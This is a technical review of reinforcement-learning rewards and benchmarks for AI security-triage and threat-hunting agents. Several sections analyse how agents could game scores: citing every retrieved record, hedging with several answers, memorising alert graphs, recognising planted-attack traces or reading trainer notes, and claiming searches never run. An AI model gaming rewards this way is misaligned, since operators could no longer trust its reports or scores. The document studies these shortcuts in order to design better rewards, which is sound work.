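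GRPO can add a distortion of its own when a model has to state a probability. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, traced it to the division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 70% of a certain kind of alert are attacks, and half of the answers in each group put the chance at 70% and half at 90%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be true. For an attack, "90%" scores 0.25 more than "70%", and for a false alarm it scores 1.10 less. On average, "90%" does worse:

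0.7 · 0.25 − 0.3 · 1.10 ≈ −0.15

After GRPO's division, the better half of each group gets +1 and the worse half gets −1, however large the difference was. An answer of "90%" now averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training pushes the model towards overconfidence. In their experiments, leaving out the division produced calibrated predictions. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, also leaves it out. Its analysis shows that the division can exaggerate probabilities, flatten them or shift them between outcomes. Neither work concerns security, but triage has the same structure, because all the answers in a group concern one alert with one outcome.

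Canale proposes using the probability a model assigns to its verdict as the confidence score, calibrated on alerts kept out of training, but he has not tried it. This approach might avoid the problem Khanna and colleagues met, since his model gives its verdict before its explanation. The calibration alerts would still need to include unfamiliar attacks. Kisielewicz and colleagues also calibrated ModernBERT on separate data, and it failed on path traversal because those data contained only known attack families.

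### Threat-intelligence text

Minerva, by Alam and colleagues, trains models on text about attacks instead of alerts. In a typical task, the model reads a description of a software flaw and names the matching category of weakness in a public catalogue. The catalogue supplies the correct answer, so a program can check the model's answer exactly. Minerva has 16 such tasks with 32,000 training examples.

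GRPO raised the average score on 12 tests for all four models that the researchers trained. They also found a way round prompts on which every attempt fails. They show the model the right answer, ask it to explain why it is right, and filter out poor explanations. The model then learns to produce the explanation from the original prompt, without the answer. CrowdStrike's self-training does much the same, but a catalogue entry is a safer starting point than an analyst's verdict. For the model Llama-3.1-8B, the average scores were:

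| Training | Four tests similar to the training tasks | Eight other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 54.4 |
| GRPO | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| GRPO and explanations | 61.7 | 59.5 |

The gains carried over to other tests, though they were smaller there. Supervised training on the bare answers beat GRPO on questions like those in training, by 58.6 to 50.3. But on a separate set of questions it scored 38.7, below both GRPO (57.4) and the untrained model (43.0).

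Canale found the reverse, that more supervised training helped with new attacks and GRPO hurt. Several differences could explain this. Canale's supervised examples included the evidence for each verdict, while Minerva's had only the answer. Minerva also has no option like closing an alert, which a model can expect to be rewarded for whenever it thinks an attack is unlikely. An unfamiliar question about a known catalogue is also probably a smaller change from training than an unfamiliar attack. Minerva's tests measure knowledge that is useful to an analyst, but a model that can match a described technique to T1078 may still be unable to tell whether the accountant's login was an attack.

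### Rewarding questions instead of verdicts

Many wrong verdicts start with a poor investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five designs of untrained AI agent on 1,247 alerts from a recorded staged attack and let them search the surrounding telemetry. Each design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When an agent's searches found nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as though finding nothing showed that the activity was harmless. A sixth design, also untrained, has one agent challenge the proposed verdict and another decide. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts but sent more alerts to analysts.

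However, the alerts would make a poor source of rewards. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules that never fired on benign activity in the sample. A program that checked only the rule number would catch 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, and a model trained on these labels could learn to rely on the rule number too.

In *I2C-GRPO*, Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026) left the verdict out of the reward. They recorded investigations of alerts from DARPA's staged attacks of 2000 and paused each one at every point where the agent had to choose its next step. At each point, three strong language models proposed questions, such as whether two machines had been in contact. Another model listed the findings these questions were meant to uncover, and a panel of three models ranked the findings by importance.

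During training, a 4-billion-parameter model proposes its own questions, and a fixed model checks which of the ranked findings each question is aimed at. With K findings on the list, the one in position k has weight (K + 1 − k)², and the main reward is

(total weight of the findings aimed at) / (total weight of the list)

On a list of ten, a question aimed at the top finding alone earns 100/385, or 26%, while one aimed at all five of the lowest findings earns 14%. The model also gets small bonuses for using the right format and for asking a question at all. The reward takes little compute because the search doesn't have to be run during training.

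Zloof and colleagues tested the model on five sets of labelled alerts. On the hardest external set, which recorded an intruder inside a network, the model's F1 score was 0.515 when it had to decide at once and 0.731 when it could ask questions and a second agent reviewed its verdict. GPT-5-mini, whose investigations supplied the training material, scored 0.594 in the same role. On a set of denial-of-service attacks, removing the reward for findings cut the score from 0.869 to 0.308.

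These scores come from sets in which one alert in five was an attack. On the denial-of-service set, the model flagged 3.15% of benign alerts and found 86% of attacks. At those rates, if one alert in 10,000 were an attack, the model would raise about 365 false alarms for each attack it found. On the intruder set, it still missed about a third of the attack alerts.

The reward doesn't use the verdict, so a company could compute it for alerts that nobody has labelled, though models' outputs then replace ground truth. The checking model usually gave the same judgment when run again, but Zloof and colleagues did not measure whether its judgments were right, and unsupported claims can earn credit. A question that none of the three expert models generated earns nothing from the list, even if it would have exposed the intruder.

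## Benchmarks that grade hunting agents against planted attacks

The triage models at CrowdStrike and in Canale's experiments judged one alert at a time. A hunting agent gets a database of telemetry and tools to search it, and decides what to look up. Four benchmarks from 2026 test such agents on attacks that the benchmark developers planted, so each has an answer key. Three of them are set up for reinforcement learning, so it matters exactly what their scores reward.

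### From two alerts to a question

For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026) staged eight multi-step attacks on Alpine Ski House, a fictional company set up on Microsoft's Azure cloud to demonstrate security products. Its telemetry fills 57 tables, which record logins, e-mails, program starts and other activity. Security tools raised alerts during the attacks, and each alert lists the accounts, addresses, files and other entities involved.

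The researchers joined the alerts and entities into a graph. To create a question, a program picks two alerts. The first alert and two of its entities become the background, and an entity attached to the second alert becomes the answer. A language model then writes the question. In the accountant's case, the background might be the alert about the Singapore login, and the question might be which malicious file her account later ran on the payroll server. The agent would search for the account's other activity, find it on that server, and name the file.

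This method produced up to 7,542 questions, of which 589 form the test set. In 413 of the test questions, a single shared entity, such as an account, links the two alerts.

A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer scores 0.4 if it names the finding one step before the answer, 0.4² = 0.16 if it names the finding two steps before, and so on. An agent that named the account but not the file would score 0.4. As in *Mastermind*, partial credit gives GRPO a training signal when every attempt fails.

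Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.293. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Wu and colleagues also changed which tables GPT-4o could search:

| Tables available | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alerts and raw logs | 0.260 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 |

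Removing the raw logs raised the score by more than three quarters, because the answers come from the alerts. A model trained with both could learn to read the alert table and ignore the logs. The test with only raw logs is closest to a threat hunt, but its questions still reveal that an attack took place and where to start looking.

The GPT-4o judge accepts an answer that lists two candidates if one of them is right. That is reasonable for a test, since security experts told the researchers that narrowing a search to two addresses is useful. But a model rewarded under this rule would learn to hedge by naming several candidates.

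Training and test questions also come from the same eight graphs, and Wu and colleagues warn that a model could memorise the connections. They split the questions so that the two sets share few connections. Keeping whole attacks out of training, as Zaro did with attack families, would be stricter. In a first trial, fine-tuning GPT-4o raised its score only from 0.293 to 0.298.

### Answers without the logs

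A model may also know the answers from its general training text. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested for this in July 2026 using Boss of the SOC, a set of investigation questions and logs that the software company Splunk published in 2017. They scored models on 31 questions about two attacks on an invented company, first with the logs and search tools and then with only the text of each question:

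| Model | Logs and tools | Question only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

Claude Fable 5 did nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8 with the logs but far worse than Opus without them. Models can guess some answers from the wording of the question, but this difference suggests that some also remember published solutions. Kassianik and colleagues consider the results consistent with this, though they can't prove it.

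Wu and colleagues thought such leakage was unlikely for their own questions because the benchmark was new. They have since made the benchmark public, so anyone who reports a score for a newer model should repeat the test without the logs.

### Writing a rule for a described attack

*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can write detection rules. The agent gets a description of an attack, 37 published threat reports, and one to three days of telemetry from Linux machines and Microsoft's cloud. The telemetry mixes ordinary activity with an emulated version of the attack. In one of the easier tasks, the agent has to write a rule to catch intruders who use the Linux program "at" to schedule commands.

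The benchmark gives points for the preparation as well as the rule:

| Step | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Finding the right threat report | 12.5% |
| Naming the ATT&CK techniques | 7.5% |
| Finding the relevant logs | 10% |
| Running at least two successful queries | 5% |
| Quality of the final rule | 65% |

The last row combines an F1 score for the rule's matches with a language model's opinion of how well the agent wrote the rule.

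In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came first among 16 model configurations with 0.637 out of 1. It earned 76% of the points for preparation but only 57% of those for the rule. An agent that prepared perfectly and then submitted a useless rule would score 0.35, just below the weakest model, o4-mini, at 0.36. The points for preparation are useful early in training, when most rules fail, but a trainer could phase them out later. The 5% for queries is especially easy to earn, since any two working queries are enough.

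The agent can also look at the records of the emulated attack before it writes the rule. A rule that matches one file name in those records might score well but miss an attacker who uses a different name. The researchers adapted several of the attacks from Atomic Red Team, whose default file names can reveal an attack. Scoring each rule on a second emulation with different file names would discourage such shortcuts.

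### A search without hints

Unlike tasks that ask an agent to answer a question about an attack or write a rule for one, *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives the agent no hints about what to look for. The agent gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and has to flag the exact times of the malicious events. A simulator builds the attack campaigns from 106 procedures in the OTRF recordings, shifting the times and disguising the names so that a model can't simply recall the published files.

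The researchers tested five models on 26 campaigns in April 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events for every ATT&CK tactic. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for five of 13 tactics, and GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reached it for none.

A news report on the same benchmark gives a much higher figure. According to Williams (2026), in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*, Claude Opus 4.6 found an average of 46% of the evidence per tactic in a test of 11 models. Both figures can be right if a few tactics account for most of the events. Suppose one tactic has 1,960 malicious events and another has 40, and an agent finds 40 of the first and 36 of the second:

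| | Events | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tactic | 1,960 | 40 | 2% |
| Second tactic | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| All events | 2,000 | 76 | 3.8% |
| Average of the two tactics | | | 46% |

The average by tactic is more useful for judging a hunt, because an analyst can often use one correct flag to find hundreds of similar events. But by either measure, the models missed whole stages of the attacks.

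Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, sells AI tools to security teams, so it benefits from the finding that a model alone isn't enough. Williams quotes its chief executive, Kumar, as saying Simbian reaches 95% accuracy in customers' networks. That figure doesn't come from the benchmark and can't be compared with its scores.

The answer key comes from Sigma rules, which are detection rules in a widely used public format. This makes labelling easy and consistent, but an agent could take a shortcut by recalling public Sigma rules, turning them into database queries and flagging every match. This is a sensible way to look for known techniques, though the low scores suggest that the models tested in April 2026 did not do it well. But a model trained on this reward would learn to reproduce existing rules. If an attack left a record that no rule matched, the key would not count it as malicious,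 and the agent would get no reward for finding it.

### From a web request to a cited report

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent three leads and a warning that any of them may be a false alarm. One lead comes from an intrusion and the other two from ordinary activity. The researchers based 56 scenarios on published reports of multi-step intrusions, mostly by known hacking groups. They used a log generator to produce 16.4 million records, covering both the attacks and the background activity. Only 10,507 of these records (0.064%) belong to attacks.

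One scenario reconstructs a 2019 intrusion by the Chinese espionage group APT27, with about 84 attack records among 166,300. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published an investigation of it by OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, which took 22 searches and lookups:

1. One lead was a web request. The agent followed the sender's address to a later request for a page called error2.aspx.
2. The server's own records showed that w3wp.exe, Microsoft's web server program, had created that file.
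3. Process numbers led from there to other programs, including s.exe and thinprobe.exe.
4. The program thinprobe.exe had opened an outside connection, which the agent matched to an encrypted session in the network monitor's log.

The agent correctly dismissed a nearby security certificate check as normal traffic. It reported that it had not proven how the attacker exploited the server or whether the web request caused the file to appear.

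The answer key contains 13 attack actions for this scenario. The agent's searches returned enough evidence for all 13, but its report properly cited enough for only ten. For one of the other three, the creation of error2.aspx, the agent put a necessary record in a different part of the report. The remaining two required a record of a program ending, which the agent retrieved but did not cite. An analyst might not mind these omissions, so the 77% score probably understates how useful the report would be.

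### Several sets of sufficient evidence

The record of the file's creation identifies the program responsible only by a number. A second record links that number to w3wp.exe, so the agent needs both to prove that w3wp.exe created the file. Of the actions that can be proved from the full telemetry, 70% require at least two records.

Different sets of log records can often prove the same action. Suppose a file server's log shows that session 51 opened the payroll file, and the VPN log and a Windows login record each show that session 51 belonged to the accountant's account. The agent can prove that the account opened the file by citing the file server's record with either of the other two. If the answer key accepted the file server's record only when paired with the VPN record, an agent that cited the Windows record instead would lose credit for a correct proof. If the key accepted any related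 records, an agent could get credit for citing only the VPN and Windows records, even though neither shows that the file was opened.

Wang and colleagues therefore list every sufficient set they know of, and call each one a witness. For an action q and a set of records S, the score is

φ_q(S) = 1 if S contains every record of at least one witness for q, and 0 otherwise

About 63% of the provable actions have more than one witness. GPT-5.5 got credit for 41.4% of actions under this strict rule, but would have got credit for 50.7% if one related record had been enough.

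Some actions are patterns, such as malware contacting a server regularly. The rule for proving this requires at least three connections over at least a minute, with the longest gap no more than twice the shortest. Gaps of 240 and 171 seconds pass, because their ratio is 1.4. One report by DeepSeek-V4-Pro got no credit because it cited three connections with gaps of 8,945 and 2,184 seconds, a ratio of 4.1. The model's searches had also returned three connections that would have passed.

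### Evidence found and evidence cited

The same rule can be applied to all the records available, to those that the agent's searches returned, and to those that its report cites. This separates three reasons for a missing action: the logs could not prove it, the agent did not find the evidence, or the agent found the evidence and left it out. The main tests covered 11 models on ten scenarios, with different logs removed in different runs. These are the shares of provable actions for some of the models:

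| Model | Sufficient evidence found | Sufficient evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 75.5% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 70.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.7% | 30.6% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 44.3% | 25.0% |

Most of GPT-6-Astra's evidence came from its own searching. With all logs available, looking up the three leads alone gave sufficient evidence for 16.4% of provable actions, while the agent found sufficient evidence for 80.3%. These results are much better than the 3.8% in Chona and colleagues' test, but the models are newer, the agents had a lead to start from, and proving an action doesn't require finding every record of it.

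Among investigations with at least three provable actions, only GPT-5.6-Sol produced any complete reports, citing sufficient evidence for all of those actions in 4.7% of cases.

An agent's average score can also stay nearly the same while the actions it proves change considerably. Wang and colleagues removed the separate network logs and compared results on the actions that were provable both with and without them. The share of these actions with sufficient citations fell only from 27.5% to 25.9%, but the agents no longer proved 35.5% of the actions they had proved before, and they proved others instead. Each condition was a separate run, so some of this is probably variation between runs. A trainer who wanted reliable investigations could run each case several times with different logs and reward the agent for proving the same actions each time.

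### Scoring higher by citing more

The main score does not penalize citing irrelevant records. An agent could therefore raise its score without investigating any better by attaching every record it had retrieved to its report. This would raise GPT-6-Astra's score from 48.2% to 75.5%, but an analyst would then have to sort through all those records.

A comparison of four agent programs, all running the model MiniMax-M3, suggests that heavy citing already affects rankings. Ref-ReAct had the highest score, 32.3%, but cited 975 background records, while the others cited 245 to 306. When Wang and colleagues randomly cut all four programs' citations in each case to the same number, Ref-ReAct dropped from first to last, with 14.2%, and Codex led with 20.7%. Heavy citing isn't necessary for a high score, though, since GPT-6-Astra scored highest of the 11 models and cited no background records. A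 training reward could subtract a little for each background record cited, although some of them are useful context.

The score also covers only the records, not what the agent writes about them. In one report, the agent claimed that malware had contacted its server every ten minutes but cited two connections 75 minutes apart. Wang and colleagues checked each of 56 reports for its description of one chosen action. Only 17 mentioned the action, and five of those added a specific detail that their evidence did not support. To discourage such claims, a trainer would need a second check that compares each sentence with its citations.

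### What training on each benchmark could teach

| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | Shortcut that training could find |
|---|---|---|
| ExCyTIn-Bench | A question about a known attack | Memorise the alert graphs, or list several answers |
| CTI-REALM | A description of the attack | Write a rule that fits one emulation |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | Logs only | Reproduce the Sigma rules behind the labels |
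| APTInvestBench | Three leads, one of them real | Recognise the log generator's attacks, or cite everything |

Of the four, a search with logs only is closest to a real hunt, but its labels depend on existing detection rules. The evidence sets in APTInvestBench are a better answer key because agents earn credit for proving what happened instead of agreeing with a rule. Their weakness is that software generated all the telemetry. Three of the 56 scenarios could involve the same hacking group and similar commands, so a trainer should put all scenarios based on the same incident in either the training data or the test data, not both. Canale's shortcut audit, which checks whether simple clues such as timing reveal the attacks, would be worth running here too.

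None of the four benchmarks reports a test on telemetry without an attack. APTInvestBench comes closest, because two of its three leads are false and the agent's instructions include deciding whether the evidence supports an incident. But all 56 scenarios contain an intrusion, and a report that claims no attack activity scores zero whenever at least one action is provable. An agent that answers "nothing found" to a question in ExCyTIn-Bench also scores zero.

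If a trainer used either score as a GRPO reward, "no attack" would always get the lowest possible score, so training would make the model give that answer less and less often. But most hunts in the networks where the model would be deployed should end with "no attack".

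## How to reward hunts that usually find nothing

If a hunter searches three months of VPN logs and finds no intruder, the network may be clean, the hunter may have searched badly, or the logs may lack the records that would have shown the intruder. A trainer who rewards only finding intruders gives a careful hunter on a clean network the same reward as one who never opened the logs.

### How often hunts find something

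Figures on how often hunts succeed are scarce. Expel, which sells hunting services, reports in *How to measure threat hunting effectiveness* that threat-intelligence and hunting teams found 2% of the incidents it investigated in 2025. Because this is a share of incidents rather than hunts, it doesn't show how many hunts found nothing.

For its annual survey, SANS asked threat hunters which attacks their hunts usually uncover, but not how often they find them. *SANS 2025 Threat Hunting Survey* (Lemon, 2025) reports that 64% named business e-mail compromise, in which a fraudster takes over or imitates a work e-mail account, and 41% named state-backed attackers. Lemon notes that e-mail fraudsters are easy to find because they rarely change their methods.

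The share of teams that formally measure whether their hunts work fell from 64% in 2024 to 51% in 2025, and to 40% in the 2026 survey of 500 practitioners (Muncaster, 2026, *Data Overtakes Skills as Top Threat Hunting Challenge, SANS Study Find*). Half of the respondents named the quality or quantity of their data as the main obstacle, so missing logs could explain many empty results. Only 11% thought hunting had improved their security by half or more, compared with 47% in 2022 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half of threat hunters say bad data is their biggest problem*). Hunts may have become less useful, but teams may also be overlooking results they no longer measure.

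PEAK, a hunting framework from Splunk, has five measures of success:

- detection rules created or improved
- incidents opened during the hunt or because of it
- gaps found and closed, such as a log that nobody collects
- vulnerabilities and wrong settings found and fixed
- attack techniques hunted

Splunk's *Measuring Hunting Success with PEAK* describes incidents opened during a hunt as a weak measure, because hunters don't control when attackers act. It favors counting the incidents that a hunt's new detection rules catch later. Microsoft now sends customers of its hunting service a summary of nearly every hunt, including those that found no threat.

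### What an empty hunt is worth

Let π be the probability, before the hunt, that the network has an intruder, and d the probability that the hunt would find an intruder who is there. If the hunt never mistakes harmless activity for an intruder, Bayes' rule gives

P(intruder | nothing found) = π · (1 − d) / [π · (1 − d) + (1 − π)]

With π at 5% and d at 80%, this is 0.01 / 0.96, or about 1%. The value of the empty result depends heavily on d:

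| Chance that the hunt would find an intruder (d) | Chance of an intruder after an empty hunt |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.3% |

If the company deleted the relevant VPN logs before the hunt, d is zero for an intruder who appears only in those logs, and the empty result is no evidence that such an intruder was absent. If the logs could reveal only half of all intruders and the hunter finds 80% of those, d is 40%.

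Running the same searches again on the same logs adds nothing, because they would miss the same intruder. A different hunt with an 80% chance of finding an intruder the first one missed would lower the probability of an undetected intruder from 1% to 0.2%.

The 80% has to come from a test, such as staging 20 attacks and counting how many the hunt finds. If it finds 16, the estimate is 80%, but with so few attacks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The chance of an intruder after an empty hunt could therefore range from 0.4% to 2.2%. The estimate also applies only to attacks like the staged ones. Suppose half of real intruders are so quiet that the hunt would find only 10% of them, while it would find 80% of the rest. It would then find 45% overall, and the chance of an intruder after an empty hunt would be 2.8%.

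Inferring d from a list of detection rules is riskier, because some rules may not work. Expel's *Hypothesis-based threat hunting services* quotes a report by another vendor, CardinalOps, which found that 10% of the rules in companies' log-monitoring software would not fire. Both companies sell a remedy, but it is easy to check whether a rule works by staging the attack it should detect.

The 5% starting estimate is also uncertain. If the company started from 20%, the same hunt would leave a 4.8% chance of an intruder. Random audits could help estimate the starting chance, but they would need to be large.

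### Paying only for finds

Suppose three agents each hunt in 100 networks, five of which have an intruder. One searches carefully, finds four of the five without raising a false alarm, and puts the chance of an intruder at 1% after each empty hunt. Another never searches, reports nothing and always answers 5%. The last reports an intruder in every network with complete certainty. If a report needs only the right verdict to count as a find, the totals are:

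| Score | Searches carefully | Never searches | Always reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per intruder found | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| The same, minus 0.1 per false alarm | 4 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Squared error of the stated probability (lower is better) | 0.99 | 4.75 | 95 |

If an agent is rewarded only for finding intrusions, its best strategy is to report one every time. A small penalty for false alarms corrects this, if somebody can tell which alarms are false. But on the 95 clean networks, an agent that searches carefully still scores no higher than one that never searches. GRPO also provides no training signal when every attempt at a hunt reports nothing, because all the attempts receive the same reward.

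Penalising computing time can make this worse. The careful agent earns an average of 0.04 points per hunt, so if the penalty for a search is larger than that, training will favour not searching. An agent that chooses its own hunts could also raise its score by looking for e-mail fraud instead of espionage.

### Paying for rules, coverage and reasoning

A trainer can reward the by-products of a PEAK hunt even when the network is clean. Splunk's *The PEAK Threat Hunting Framework* argues that developing a new way to detect attacks, or discovering a blind spot, is often worth more in the long run than finding another incident.

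Rewarding an agent for the number of detection rules it writes and logging gaps it reports is easy to exploit. The agent could split one rule into ten, write rules that never fire, or report every log the company has chosen not to collect. The trainer can prevent some of this by testing each rule on a staged attack and on a month of ordinary telemetry. The trainer can also check a claimed gap by carrying out the attack technique and seeing whether the logs record it. Rules that pass would make the company safer, but the agent could write ten good rules about malware and still miss an intruder using the accountant's password.

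To encourage the agent to search widely, the reward could be coverage, the share of machine and technique combinations it has searched. With 2,000 machines and nine techniques, there are 18,000 combinations. But an agent could run one query for logins at three in the morning and claim to have checked all 2,000 machines for stolen passwords. That query would miss an intruder who logs in at any other hour. A query with a misspelled field name would return nothing on any machine, which looks the same as a clean result.

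The trainer could give credit only for queries that also find a staged example of the technique. The reward then measures d for each technique, much as Cai and colleagues' coverage formula does for detectors. The combinations should count differently, or the agent will start with the ones that take the least work. Splunk points out that hunting for the early stages of an attack leaves more time to stop it, which is a reason to give those stages more weight.

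A person or another model can also grade the agent's reasoning. The judge might check whether the agent chose a plausible kind of attack, searched the right logs and considered innocent explanations. This works on clean networks too, but the judge can't confirm whether there was an intruder either, so the agent could earn a high grade by writing a convincing report. Comparing the report with the query log would expose searches the agent claimed but never ran, though not searches it ran only because they look thorough.

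Good explanations and correct verdicts also don't always go together. In Moosmann and colleagues' experiment, a judge who graded explanations would have marked down most of the analysts' correct verdicts. Grading explanations is probably more useful for rejecting careless hunts than for choosing between two that look competent.

### Scoring a stated probability

Instead of a verdict, the agent can state a probability q that the network has an intruder. Let y be 1 if there is one and 0 if there isn't, and let the penalty be (q − y)², known as the Brier score. If the true probability, given everything in the logs, is p, the average penalty is

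p · (1 − q)² + (1 − p) · q² = (q − p)² + p · (1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the agent's answer, so the average penalty is lowest when q equals p, and exaggerating or understating the danger raises it. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

This score also rewards searching. In the table, the agent that never searches is well calibrated, since 5% of the networks have an intruder, but its total penalty is nearly five times the careful agent's. Nearly all the difference comes from the five networks with an intruder. On each clean network, answering 1% instead of 5% lowers the penalty by only 0.0024 points.

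The Brier score therefore barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If the true figure is 1%, an agent loses less than 0.0001 points on average by answering 0.1% instead. The same mistake loses about 0.015 points under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what turned out to be true. However, an agent that answers 0% when there is an intruder scores minus infinity, so the trainer has to set a minimum answer, such as 0.01%. With GRPO, the trainer should also leave out the division by the group's standard deviation, because it distorts the probabilities the agent states.

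Both scores need the true value of y, but in a real network the trainer knows only whether somebody has found an intruder so far. Suppose that only a quarter of the intruders missed by the hunt are ever discovered, and that the trainer counts every other network as clean. After a hunt that finds nothing, the agent then scores best by answering about 0.26%, not 1%, because it is learning to predict discoveries instead of intrusions.

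Staged attacks in a controlled network avoid this problem and also let the trainer teach the agent to allow for missing logs. The trainer could delete the VPN log from some networks, chosen regardless of whether they contain an attack. If no other log could reveal the intruder, the best answer after an empty hunt returns to 5%. An agent that still answered 1% would score about 0.04 points lower on average under the logarithmic score.

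### Planting attacks in secret

Airports already test their screeners with planted threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes threat image projection, which many countries require. The system inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

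A company could plant attacks in its own telemetry and reward the agent for finding them. It would then have known attacks among its real users and logs, and could measure d directly for the kinds of attack it planted. But a network without a planted attack may still contain a real one. If the agent reports something nobody planted, an analyst has to investigate before the trainer treats the report as a mistake, for the same reason as with the students' unmatched reports in Rosso and colleagues' experiment.

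The agent could find planted attacks without hunting well by recognising traces of the tool that inserted them, or by reading the trainer's notes if it can access them. It could also stop searching after it finds the planted attack and miss a real intruder on another machine. Radiologists call a similar problem "satisfaction of search", in which they may overlook a second abnormality after finding the first. A trainer could sometimes plant two unrelated attacks and give extra reward for finding both.

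### What people miss when targets are rare

Planting attacks also makes them more common, and in experiments, people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images that somewhat resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Two years later, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. As the share of images with a tool fell from 50% to 2%, the miss rate rose from 10% to 31% for the ten people who could not change their answers. For the ten who could correct their previous answer by pressing a key, it rose only from 4% to 10%, an increase that could be chance in a group of that size. Many people had evidently noticed the tool but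 had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

Much rarer targets are even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested the effect in security in *Hacking The Human*. Participants handled 300 e-mails in a simulated office job, and either 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed at the 1% rate, although each person in that condition saw only about three. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people become worse at noticing the remaining attacks as automatic filters stop more of them. Threat hunters are always in this position, since they look for intruders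 that the automatic tools have missed.

Attempts to help people detect rare targets have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and other colleagues tried seven remedies. The only one that improved detection was adding occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

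Becker and colleagues compared such a burst with planted targets scattered through the task. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Each student did the task twice, once with 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T, and once with the 250 plus 50 extra displays that gave feedback. For 50 of the students, the extra displays were scattered among the ordinary ones and always contained a T. The other 52 saw the extra displays in a single burst, and only half of them contained a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the task included the extra ones, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

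In another experiment, students searched for both T and O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. A further experiment suggested that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common, rather than through feedback alone. Planting may also help no more than adding a second searcher. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people check each image.

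### Planting attacks at the wrong rate

Some causes of these misses probably don't apply to models. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A model doesn't get bored during a long search or press a key too quickly out of habit.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people become more reluctant to report a target as targets get rarer, which lowers both detections and false alarms. Reward training pushes a model toward the same reluctance when attacks are rare. The result with T and O resembles that of Zaro's experiments, in which detectors often missed attack families left out of their training. A trainer should therefore plant many kinds of attack and keep some kinds for testing only.

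The main difference is that overestimating the base rate is useful for people who report too few targets, but is an error for an agent that has to state a probability. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, the scattered targets raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%.

Suppose a trainer plants attacks in half of the training networks and the agent finds 80% of them. After an empty hunt in training, the best answer is

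0.5 · 0.2 / (0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

In a company where the starting probability is 5%, the right answer after the same hunt is 1%. An agent that still answers 17% would make nearly every clean network seem to need another investigation. People make a similar mistake. Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware* reports that people searching for items that were frequently present often reported them when they were absent.

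Planting attacks in only 5% of the networks would avoid the error, but the trainer would need 400 hunts to include 20 attacks, compared with 40 hunts when half of the networks contain one. The trainer can instead keep planting attacks in half of the networks, and give a weight of 0.1 to each network with an attack and 1.9 to each network without one. This restores the 5% rate on average, and the agent practises on ten times as many different attacks per hunt as it would if only 5% of the networks contained one. As before, with GRPO the trainer must apply these weights after the comparison within each group.

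The trainer could also vary the planting rate and tell the agent the rate before each hunt, so that the agent learns to use whatever figure a company supplies. The trainer would need to test this on rates not seen in training, since the agent might ignore the figure or rely on it instead of searching.

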